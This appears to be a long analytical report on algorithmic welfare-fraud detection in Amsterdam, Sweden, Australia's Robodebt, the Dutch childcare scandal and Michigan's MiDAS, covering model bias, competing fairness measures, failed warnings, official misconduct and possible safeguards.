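Before the model affected anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those it flagged. The model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers had been. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had also been biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men.

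The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that hadn't, they did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicious applications and characteristics associated with a non-Western nationality.

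On the old applications, the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between parents caring full-time for their children and other applicants grew, although the developers hadn't meant to change anything for parents.

In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on all new applications for about three months. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations went up instead of down, and the share that were justified hardly changed. The city shelved the project that November.

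The pilot probably produced too many flags because developers had set the threshold using data in which suspicious cases were much too common. They could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may be due to chance, since the pilot was short. The city also supplied only totals, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Whatever the cause, the correction did not work on the pilot's applicants, although it had worked on the previous year's.

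### Why a model can't be fair in every way

Whether Amsterdam's first model was biased against foreigners depends on what one counts. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures from the same results:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
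| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the last, because a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake. A city official could have used accurate numbers from the last row to argue that the model favored foreigners, and a campaigner could have used equally accurate numbers from the third to argue the opposite.

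The city chose the second measure, arguing that the burden of needless investigations should fall evenly. It rejected the last one as mostly about efficiency.

The measures disagree because the groups had different base rates. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others had the label "investigation worthy". Those labels may be biased, but any difference in base rates, real or not, makes the measures disagree.

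Let *p* be a group's base rate, *d* the share of bad claims that the model catches and *f* the share of good claims that it wrongly flags. Correct flags then make up *p* × *d* of the group, and wrong flags make up (1 − *p*) × *f*. The number of wrong flags for each correct one is therefore:

(1 − precision) / precision = (1 − *p*) × *f* / (*p* × *d*)

Solving for *f* gives:

*f* = *d* × *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision

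If two groups have the same *d* and the same precision but different values of *p*, they can't have the same *f*, unless the model flags no one wrongly.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Two groups have 1,000 claimants each, and 10% of the claims in the first group and 20% in the second are wrong. In both groups, the model flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones.

| | First group | Second group |
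|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
| Correct claims flagged | 90 of 900 | 80 of 800 |
| Precision | 80 of 170, or 47% | 160 of 240, or 67% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less likely to be correct in the first group. For 67% of flags in that group to be correct while still catching 80 wrong claims, the agency could wrongly flag only 40 people there, or 4.4% of those with correct claims. People with correct claims in the second group would then be more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in the first.

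A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes about everyone and could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that reducing one kind of bias always makes another worse. But an agency that has already built its best model and can only adjust it will have to choose which bias to reduce, and that choice is about values rather than statistics. When a flag leads to frozen payments or a home visit, there seems to be a much stronger case for protecting honest people from false flags than for making every flag equally reliable.

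### Does the targeting follow real risk?

Agencies defend risk scoring mainly by arguing that some groups make more mistakes or commit more fraud. An agency with a limited number of investigators will find more overpayments by focusing on the groups where they are most common, and ignoring the difference would mean more needless checks for everyone else.

A count of people caught committing fraud depends on whom officials checked, as with groups A and B above. This limits what can be concluded from figures like those in Brussels Signal's *Sweden* (2024), which says a report by Sweden's Social Insurance Agency found that foreign-born people accounted for around 80% of undue assistance payments and were overrepresented in all other kinds of benefit fraud. A random sample is better evidence, and Sweden has one.

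The same agency used a learned model to select people who claimed temporary parental benefit, which pays parents for days off work with a sick child. In 2018 a supervisory body concluded that the model didn't meet the standard of equal treatment, and the agency rejected its findings. Reporters later obtained the data, which cover 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of the people and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* gives these comparisons:

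| | How much more likely the model was to select them | How much more likely it was to flag them if they had made no mistake | How precise its flags were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Over 1.5 times | Over 1.7 times | Slightly less |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times as precise |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times as precise |
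| Income below the median, compared with above | Nearly 3 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times as precise |

The defence fails for women. In the random sample they made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was wrong about them more often. An earlier experiment supports this conclusion. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), based on random checks in 2006, estimated that 19% of women's use of the benefit was unjustified, compared with 28% of men's. These figures are shares of use, so women could still have accounted for as much of the lost money as men if they claimed more days.

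The defence is stronger for the other groups. The model's flags were correct more often for people with a foreign background than for people with a Swedish background. One would expect the opposite if it had flagged people with a foreign background too readily. These groups still made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people who made mistakes in the random sample. However, the model selected only about 0.5% of claimants, and a modest difference in average risk between groups can become a large difference in how often their members get the very highest scores.

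So the agency could fairly say that checking these groups more often found more mistakes, but not that it found more fraud. Staff who checked the random sample didn't investigate whether mistakes were deliberate, and the agency counted any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud. By that standard, almost a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent, but with a limit of four days, the figure would have been just over 6%.

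The courts found far less fraud still. The agency investigated 5,520 suspected cases in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported results in 1,054 cases, with 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Intent is hard to prove, so some guilty people will have escaped conviction, but an agency that defines two wrong days as fraud is likely to find a lot of it.

The agency also argued that a flag does no harm, because a human investigator makes the final decision and people entitled to the benefit receive it. That is difficult to accept, because investigators in Amsterdam could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and new applicants in the Netherlands got no money while officials checked their claims. Honest people who are flagged go through this because other people with similar characteristics made mistakes.

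The Swedish agency had designed its own fairness test, but it was very easy to pass. A group failed the first step only if its share of those selected was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so the model could have selected about three and a half women for every man before anyone had to look further.

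Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, opened an investigation in June 2025. The welfare agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case that November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

The agency probably doesn't know much more about its own biases now. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, examined seven public bodies, including this one, and found that they had limited knowledge of where their decisions might discriminate. They were unsure how to look for discrimination without breaking the rules on personal data. This is difficult because an agency needs to know people's backgrounds to find out whether a seemingly neutral variable is a proxy for them.

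The agency's explanation for giving up the model weakens its earlier defence. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the agency had stopped using the model so it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI rules, and that it no longer needed the model because employers now report staff absences. The agency expected these records to be fairly accurate. They show whether a particular parent was off work on the days claimed, so the agency can look for false claims without first asking which kinds of parents tend to make them.

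## Why did warnings fail to stop the harm?

Lawyers, judges and officials warned about all three systems well before the harm stopped. In Australia, the warnings began before the first false debt. In the table, a warning counts as clear if someone with relevant expertise told the agency that a practice was wrong or that a fairer one was possible.

| Practice | First clear warning | When it stopped | Time between |
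|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: debts based only on averaged income | Late 2014, from government lawyers and policy staff | November 2019 | About 5 years |
| Netherlands: reclaiming a whole year's allowance over any error | 2009, from the State Advocate | December 2019 | About 10 years |
| Netherlands: refusing payment plans because of "intent or gross negligence" | By February 2018, from the National Ombudsman | Late 2019 | Just under 2 years |
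| Michigan: findings of fraud by software alone | April 2014, from a judge who cleared a claimant | August 2015 | 1 year and 4 months |

It is debatable when each delay began. The State Advocate thought the Dutch rule was "arguable", so he was pointing out a fairer option rather than warning that the rule was illegal. In August 2013, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs called full repayment a very severe penalty for parents who hadn't known they were breaking the rules. Counting from then, the delay was a little over six years. The Michigan judge blamed a fault in the software, not the rule that treated silence as fraud. Other people may have complained earlier.

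### Lawyers and staff inside the agencies

Two Australian departments shared responsibility for benefits. Human Services paid them and collected debts, while Social Services was in charge of policy and knew the law better. In June 2014, Human Services staff under pressure to check more claims proposed using averages. They wrote that the law was no barrier, citing a section that allows a form of averaging in a few circumstances. The royal commission found that they had completely misunderstood that section, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

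The departments discussed the idea that October in meetings without an agenda or minutes. Social Services disliked it and consulted its own lawyers, who advised that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Policy staff added that the amounts might be wrong.

Human Services had similar evidence. In its own analysis that year, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount given by the manual method that averaging was meant to replace, though some of the differences may have been small. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch behind the proposal, had reservations about the lack of testing, as Macdonald reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023).

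In January 2015 an official at Social Services emailed Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, and strongly advised against the proposal. Wilson later agreed that the legal advice he described was "unequivocal". Social Services sent its objections to Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the proposal at Human Services. He passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". One of them sent back a reply drafted by another official, Jayson Ryman. Ryman, Withnell and the colleague who sent the reply later accepted that it gave no sensible answer to the legal advice.

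Withnell then removed any mention of averaging or the need for new legislation from the draft briefing for the minister. After Social Services objected again, the version Scott Morrison signed in February did mention legislation, but a reader couldn't easily tell that averaging was the reason it was needed.

Lawyers had another chance to stop the scheme in 2017. Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel at Human Services, testified that he had raised concerns that year. *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (InDaily, 2023) reports that senior public servants said they had questioned the legality of averaging but that nothing happened. Meanwhile, an in-house lawyer at Social Services wrote a new opinion that the department could use averages "as a last resort". The opinion cited no legislation or case, and the royal commission found that the lawyer had been under pressure. *‘Compromised’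 in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes the commission's wider criticism that the legal teams of both departments lacked a consistent professional ethos.

In the Netherlands, the best-known internal warning is the Palmen memo of March 2017. In it, the legal specialist Sandra Palmen told the managers of the benefits department that the department had made mistakes in the CAF 11 case, in which it had treated a childcare agency's customers as suspects, and that it should compensate the parents. The managers decided to keep investigating the parents one by one instead. They didn't tell the state secretary about the memo, according to the House of Representatives inquiry of 2020. The inquiry also found that the department's legal adviser, who was supposed to make sure it applied the law correctly, wasn't independent enough to do so.

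Tax officials had also tried to soften the all-or-nothing rule. In late 2014 they proposed reclaiming only the part of the contribution that parents had failed to pay. The lower-income family in the earlier example would have owed €200 instead of €9,000. Eric Wiebes, then the state secretary for finance, supported the idea and offered to raise it with the minister of social affairs, Lodewijk Asscher, if their officials couldn't agree. Asscher's officials rejected it in 2015. Nobody at the tax authority reminded Wiebes of his offer, and he gave it no further thought.

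Asscher was in charge of childcare policy and Wiebes of the department that carried it out, so each could regard a solution as the other's job. This explains that particular failure better than fear of fraud does, since the tax authority, which had adopted the rule out of suspicion, was by then asking to relax it.

### What ministers and parliaments knew

The Australian Cabinet approved Robodebt without a clear explanation of how it worked. The March 2015 budget submission didn't mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". An official at Human Services had removed the reference to averaging from a draft, and testified that one of two superiors had told him to. The royal commission couldn't conclude that he had meant to mislead Cabinet.

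Ministers were unlikely to discover the omission by themselves. The proposal was one of 51 in the social services budget alone, and the Cabinet committee that examined spending met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, its members worked mainly from Department of Finance summaries and usually paid little attention to the attached documents. The checklist entry that no legislation was necessary therefore had a great deal of influence.

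Morrison was better placed than his colleagues to question the scheme, because he had signed the earlier briefing that said legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought that if he had asked why it no longer was, the head of Social Services would probably have asked Wilson, who would have asked her staff. Morrison would then have heard that the department now understood how the scheme complied with the law. His question would have helped only if somebody outside this chain had answered it. The commission thought that competent, independent legal advice would very likely have prevented Cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law.

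Dutch ministers and members of parliament received more warnings, but each warning was usually about a single childcare agency. In November 2010, Richard de Mos, a member of parliament, proposed that the government reclaim money from fraudulent agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. Parliament passed his motion. Two months later the minister responsible, Henk Kamp, replied that the law required the tax authority to reclaim the money from the parents, who could then sue the agency. Parliament left the rule in place, even though it had identified the injustice early.

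In late 2013 a committee of ministers led by Prime Minister Mark Rutte wrote to parliament that deliberate fraud and honest mistakes were different, and that officials should start from trust. The letter had almost no effect on the benefits department, which was stopping the allowances of whole groups of parents at the time. Ministers later complained of a "layer of loam" in the tax authority that kept important information from reaching them.

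Parliament also received false and incomplete answers. In September 2017, members asked whether parents in the CAF 11 case had suffered unnecessarily. Wiebes told them there was no evidence of this, though he had already seen a critical report by the National Ombudsman. He later called his answer "idiotic". The government withheld the most important parts of the Palmen memo, and released the full memo only after somebody read out Palmen's legal advice at a public hearing in November 2020. It often justified such secrecy as a way to protect officials' personal policy views, a practice known as the Rutte doctrine.

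Poor information only partly excuses parliament, which had passed the law without a general hardship clause and pressed ministers to be tougher on fraud. When parliament set up the 2020 inquiry, it didn't ask the committee to examine parliament's own role. The committee still blamed legislators for the rigid law, and a second inquiry later examined parliament's conduct more closely. In Michigan, legislators had also complained when the unemployment agency planned to pursue fewer small cases, so its managers had little reason to expect praise for slowing down.

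### Two ombudsmen in 2017

In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organizations, explained the fault in Robodebt's averaging to the minister. The Australian Ombudsman began to investigate Robodebt the next month, when the news was full of stories about wrong debts. An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies but usually can't overrule them.

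According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), Social Services first responded to the Ombudsman's investigation by sending the new legal opinion that supported averaging, but not the 2014 advice against it. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, the department sent that too, but falsely claimed that new legislation was no longer necessary because Human Services had since changed the scheme to give people an opportunity to correct the tax office's figures.

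The opportunity had been part of the proposal from the beginning, and it didn't solve the legal problem. The department withheld its 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that it had asked them about essentially the same scheme.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt complied with the law and government policy. Human Services, which had paused the online system in January to fix problems, then restarted it. The royal commission thought the scheme should have ended or changed drastically at the beginning of 2017. By the end of that January, fewer than a quarter of the roughly 433,000 people eventually affected had received an averaged debt from the online version, so stopping then might have spared most of them.

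Deception can't fully explain the Ombudsman's conclusion. By the time of the report, the office had two contradictory legal opinions, and the one supporting averaging cited no law. The office relied on the people it was investigating to explain why their earlier advice no longer applied, although it could have asked an independent lawyer to settle the question.

The Dutch Ombudsman reached the right conclusion, but the tax authority treated it as applying to only one case. The Ombudsman's August 2017 report on the CAF 11 parents recommended apologies and compensation. Officials offered apologies only to parents whose allowance they had wrongly stopped, and only after reinvestigating each parent. Parents who wanted compensation had to apply for damages.

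His officials told Menno Snel, who succeeded Wiebes that October, that they had changed their methods in 2016 and that the case was isolated, and he believed them. The Ombudsman had also pointed out that the law entitled parents to a second chance to send documents. The tax authority at first gave this second chance only in fraud investigations and certain other intensive checks. It extended the practice in 2020, after press coverage and further questions from the Ombudsman.

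The Ombudsman also asked about parents who had been denied payment plans. In February 2018 officials told Snel that such people could spend many years on the minimum income. The tax authority began telling parents that they could ask it to stop deducting old debts from their current childcare allowance. This helped some families pay for childcare, but officials kept applying the label of intent or gross negligence until late 2019.

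### The Australian corruption findings

The royal commission sent information about six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the chapter is now public. The anti-corruption body first decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that the body's commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and a retired judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reopened the matter. A deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, heard evidence in private from 39 people over 35 days.

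The results came out on March 11, 2026, in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026). They differ considerably from what the royal commission had concluded:

| Person and role at the time | Royal commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 |
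| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary at Social Services | Knowingly acted in a way that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or did so | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Same finding as for Wilson | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief lawyer at Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
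| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Knowingly took part in misleading a Cabinet committee, and tried to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | Raised the question of whether he knew the submission was misleading or dishonestly avoided finding out | No corrupt conduct |

The two commissions disagree about what Social Services believed in early 2015. The royal commission thought nobody closely involved could have believed averaging was no longer part of the scheme, because the planned number of reviews hadn't changed and the savings had hardly changed. The anti-corruption commission found that Withnell had told two Social Services officers the scheme wouldn't involve averaging. It also accepted that assurances from Human Services had persuaded Wilson the scheme would be lawful. On this account, her department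 dropped its warning because people it trusted said the problem no longer existed.

Wilson later discovered that Human Services was using averages after all. She could have told the Ombudsman this in 2017. Instead, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), she left the 2014 advice out of the first response and, in the second, made statements she knew were misleading. The commission formally found that she misled the Ombudsman or attempted to.

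The commission didn't refer anyone for prosecution. It decided there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove offenses by Withnell or Wilson beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a criminal court couldn't use key admissions from the commission's investigation. Its findings of corrupt conduct required a lower standard of proof, the balance of probabilities.

The later investigation had more evidence about these six people, so its findings should probably carry more weight where the two conflict. For example, the royal commission believed Campbell had told the consulting firm PwC not to finish a critical report on the scheme. The later investigation asked PwC for any record of such an instruction from Human Services and found none in the eight documents PwC produced. But the investigation's hearings were private, so outsiders can't judge the witnesses for themselves. The investigation also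 agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of the departments, but noted that even serious maladministration isn't necessarily corruption.

### Auditors looked for lost money

Michigan's Auditor General published two critical audits of the unemployment agency and its software in 2016. The first showed that the number of appeals waiting for a judge rose from June 2013 and peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases that didn't involve fraud. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but a figure that low should still have worried the agency's managers.

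The second audit, in April, recommended that the agency gather more information before finding fraud and explain its accusations better, FOX 17 reported. Both recommendations were sensible, but the audits came too late to stop the fully automated findings, which the agency had ended the previous August. They could still help people already accused and prevent similar mistakes. Auditors published a follow-up to the April audit nearly four years later, when the agency was also struggling to answer its phones, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020).

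Auditors had also encouraged the agency to be tougher. In 2011 they criticized it for missing overpayments and fraud. The Associated Press (2017) reported that in January 2017, in at least the fifth critical audit since 2011, they complained that the agency still wasn't aggressive enough in pursuing employers who owed money. After the pandemic they found that it had set fraud penalties too low about half the time and might have missed another $840 million. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that they blamed faulty programming of the fraud-detection software.

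These criticisms may all have been correct, since an agency can miss real fraud while also accusing honest people. But an auditor can find missing penalties in the agency's accounts, whereas a false debt paid without complaint looks like a successful recovery. Dutch auditors had similar priorities. When Frans Weekers became state secretary for finance in 2010, his briefing noted that two audit bodies had warned for years about fraud and uncertainty over whether benefit payments were lawful.

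The federal government was no better placed to notice Michigan's false accusations. The Department of Labor estimated the amount of benefits the state shouldn't have paid, not how many people it had wrongly accused. Federal officials also took the state agency's word for what people owed and diverted their tax refunds to it at its request, which helped it collect mistaken debts.

### Winning a case didn't change the rule

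Australians could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed the evidence and could replace the department's decision with its own. In 2017 the tribunal found that the government couldn't legally enforce robodebts. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted to the royal commission that she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

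Human Services followed such decisions only for the people who had won them. It could have appealed if it thought the tribunal was wrong, but it didn't. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, whereas an appeal to the second level would have made them public. So other people with averaged debts, and their lawyers, had no easy way to find out that the same argument had already succeeded.

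The failure to appeal protected the government from bad publicity, but that doesn't prove the government held back for that reason. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the royal commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials' attention. Agencies sometimes leave such cases to fairly junior lawyers. Disorganization could explain why a manager never saw a particular ruling, but it hardly explains why the department kept rejecting the same argument for years.

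Human Services also avoided a ruling in an earlier Federal Court case by recalculating a woman's debt using her actual income instead of defending the average, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). Craig Storen, a former general manager, told the royal commission that the department still believed averaging was valid. Catherine Holmes asked him why, in that case, it hadn't let the court decide. The scheme continued for eight months after the department received legal advice that averaging was unlawful. The Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, then reached a similar conclusion in September 2019, shortly before the Amato case ended the scheme.

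The Department of Social Services still sometimes ignores the tribunal. In August 2024 a tribunal ruling cast doubt on how the department recalculated another set of old debts. That October the department announced that it would keep using its own interpretation of the law. This time it did so publicly, so others could challenge it.

Michigan claimants faced a similar problem. A lawyer told FOX 17 that people took time off work and traveled to fraud hearings, only to have their cases dismissed when they arrived. Each dismissal cleared one person, but the agency could still accuse others under the same rule.

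Many others never got a hearing because they had missed the appeal deadline, often without having seen the agency's notices. The people the agency had treated least fairly were therefore the least likely to appear before a judge. Judges could correct the mistakes they saw, but they could not know how many more people were in the same position.

### How silence became approval

The Dutch courts heard many cases but sided with the tax authority. After choosing the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, the authority sought court rulings to confirm it. The Council of State accepted the rule in a series of cases from 2011. Its judges held that the law prescribed the rule's main elements, and that they therefore didn't have to consider whether the repayments were proportionate. The Council's separate advisory department had foreseen the danger in 2004, when it recommended a hardship clause.

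The rulings soon made it harder for others to object. In 2012 Weekers wanted to ask the parents in one case only for the contributions they hadn't paid, and his officials had also advised against reclaiming everything. That December the Council of State upheld full repayment. His officials then told him he no longer had another legal option, and he gave way.

This was probably too pessimistic. Bert Marseille, a law professor who testified to the 2020 inquiry, was convinced that the courts would have accepted a gentler rule if the tax authority had adopted one. If a parent couldn't account for 10% of their contribution, for example, the authority could have taken back 10% of the allowance. Another professor, Zijlstra, thought it possible but unlikely that the judges would have changed their minds earlier, because they had treated the strict rule as legally binding.

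Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, argued that the tax authority should have acted first because it could see the consequences much better than a court. His is the most persuasive of the three views, because a judge saw one family's debt at a time, while the authority knew how many families owed it money and how much. Even if Zijlstra was right about the judges, ministers could have proposed changing the law at any time, but officials never gave them a concrete proposal.

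Dutch judges left the choice of rule to the tax authority and the legislators. The authority took the rulings as proof that it was right, and ministers concluded that the law gave them no alternative. Similarly, in Australia, Cabinet took the absence of a legal warning as a sign that Social Services was satisfied, and Human Services restarted the online system after the Ombudsman found nothing unlawful. There is less evidence of this in Michigan, where the main problem was that independent checks came late and reached too few people.

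Fear of fraud made the warnings easier to dismiss. The Dutch inquiry found that Weekers, Wiebes and Asscher had all thought the complaints concerned fraud cases, because officials had presented them that way. A minister who hears that a fraudster has to repay a large sum has little reason to investigate. When Robodebt was criticized in early 2017, Australian ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who didn't deserve it.

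However, the fear of being cheated is a poor explanation for misleading a colleague or an ombudsman. Withnell had a budget measure to deliver on an unrealistic timetable, and Wilson would have had to admit that her department had failed to check what Human Services was doing. Dutch officials worried that compensating one group of parents would set an expensive precedent. People with no particular suspicion of claimants could have acted the same way for these reasons.

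In the Netherlands, the benefits department reexamined the evidence behind the CAF 11 investigation only after journalists from the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws asked questions about it. On June 4, 2019, Snel learned that the department had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. Over the summer he found out that other groups of parents had similar problems, but he agreed to let the tax authority continue forced collection from them. The collection stopped in early November, when parliament insisted.

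## Which safeguards would have stopped these systems, and do they exist now?

The people who warned about these systems usually had no power to stop them. A good safeguard blocks a decision until officials have met some condition, such as getting pay records from an employer. The table gives estimates of how much difference six safeguards would have made if officials had followed them.

| Safeguard | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance | MiDAS |
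|---|---|---|---|
| Independent legal advice before approval | Very likely stopped it before launch | Little, since the department got advice and chose the harsher option | Might have stopped fully automated findings before launch |
| Evidence before any accusation | Prevented most false debts | Protected families in suspect groups, but not from full repayment over small errors | Prevented most false findings |
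| Human review | Little, unless staff could reject the average | None, since staff already reviewed the cases | Little, unless staff could reject the rules |
| Notice that arrives and states the grounds | Fewer false debts | Fewer stopped allowances | Far fewer false findings |
| Recovery paused during appeal | Less harm to people who appealed | Less harm to people who appealed | Less harm to people who appealed |
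| Independent audit and published rules | Probably ended it years earlier | Probably exposed the use of nationality sooner | Probably exposed the errors within months |

### Legal advice before approval

Robodebt is the clearest case for independent legal advice, because it had no legal basis and government lawyers noticed this before Cabinet approved the scheme. The royal commission recommended three rules for budget proposals. Each proposal should state whether it needs new legislation to be lawful. Departments should attach any legal advice on that question when they send the proposal to other agencies or Cabinet ministers. They should also state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed the advice and agrees with it.

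In 2015 officials removed the warning by cutting a few words from the submission. Under these rules, hiding it would also have meant withholding a legal opinion that people in another department knew about. A minister could still go ahead if the Solicitor disagreed, because departments only have to state the Solicitor's answer. BTW Media reports that the government's March 2026 progress update described stronger expectations for legal advice on budget proposals.

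Michigan law required staff to examine claims, so a lawyer who compared it with the state's plan for full automation should have seen the conflict. In the Netherlands, the State Advocate did advise the benefits department. He thought it could defend two options, and it chose the stricter one.

Legal advice can't protect people from a harsh law, and a government can change the law afterwards. The Australian Greens' March 2026 press release, *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*, says the government introduced legislation in 2025 to retrospectively legalize collecting more than A$4 billion in welfare debts. It also cites an Ombudsman's finding that the two departments had failed to comply with social security law for six years.

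### Evidence before an accusation

Australian officials would have avoided most of the false debts if they had asked employers for fortnightly pay records before demanding money. In Deanna Amato's case, the cafe and the bank both answered within two weeks.

Officials stopped checking employers' records to save staff time, but on their own estimate of the savings they could have afforded the checks. Suppose, for illustration, that each check cost A$200. Checking all 866,857 discrepancies would have cost about A$173 million, less than a sixth of the A$1.1 billion the department expected to save. The department would also have had to hire many people and wait longer for the money. But a government that believed claimants owed this much had good reason to pay for proof, and the checks threatened the savings mainly because so many of the debts weren't real.

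Michigan now has this safeguard on paper and partly in practice, because a discrepancy found by a computer is no longer enough for a finding of fraud.

Requiring evidence against each family would have protected Dutch parents whose allowance the department stopped because it suspected their childcare agency. It wouldn't have helped the family that did leave €200 unpaid. They needed a fairer law, because the existing rule turned that small error into a debt of €9,000. Repayments became proportionate in December 2019, and in 2020 parliament added a general hardship clause to the law.

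Dutch law also still lacked a right to make a mistake in January 2025, when the House of Representatives debated the cabinet's response to the second parliamentary inquiry (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Stultiens, an opposition member, complained that the cabinet had put off introducing this right. A large majority of the House had voted the previous year to adopt all the inquiry's recommendations.

### Does human review work?

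Governments often promise that a person will make the final decision, but human involvement did not stop these systems. Dutch staff reviewed all of the nearly 93,000 applications their model selected, and an Australian officer approved Amato's false debt. When Michigan rechecked fraud findings that staff had helped make, it reversed almost half of them.

One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always right. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

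*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them more alert to discrimination.

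These results suggest that officials may defer to confident advice in general, so replacing a risk score with a colleague's hunch might not help. The experiments also can't reproduce a backlog or a savings target, and either could make an official less willing to question a flag.

Investigators can do a lot of damage if they defer to the test even occasionally. In the earlier example of a million claimants, the test flagged 9,000 fraudsters and 49,500 honest people. An independent investigator upheld 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. The next table shows what happens if the investigator approves some of the flags without really looking at them.

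| Flags approved without a real check | Fraudsters accused | Honest people accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,100 | 2,475 | 77% |
| One in ten | 8,190 | 7,178 | 53% |
| Half | 8,550 | 25,988 | 25% |
| All | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |

If reviewers approve one flag in ten without checking it, the number of honest people accused nearly triples, because most flags are wrong. An agency could measure how often this happens by secretly adding cases with known answers and counting how many innocent people its reviewers clear.

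In the Netherlands, however, severe rules were probably a bigger problem than deference to the model. The model only chose which applications to check, and staff seem to have applied the same rules to everyone. Even a reviewer who judges the facts independently can't help a family if the rules require full repayment.

Reviewers also need the power to overrule the system. Since late 2025, an automated tool has determined how much support older Australians get to live at home. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney as saying that staff could not override a result they believed was wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government agreed to a fix, but Chaney objects that it covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". The tool allocates care and doesn't look for fraud, but it shares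 one of the worst features of MiDAS in that the people closest to a case couldn't correct the result.

### Notice that reaches the person

Amato never saw the eight letters the department sent to her old address, and many people in Michigan never saw messages in accounts they had stopped using. Better notice would have let more of them answer before the agencies decided.

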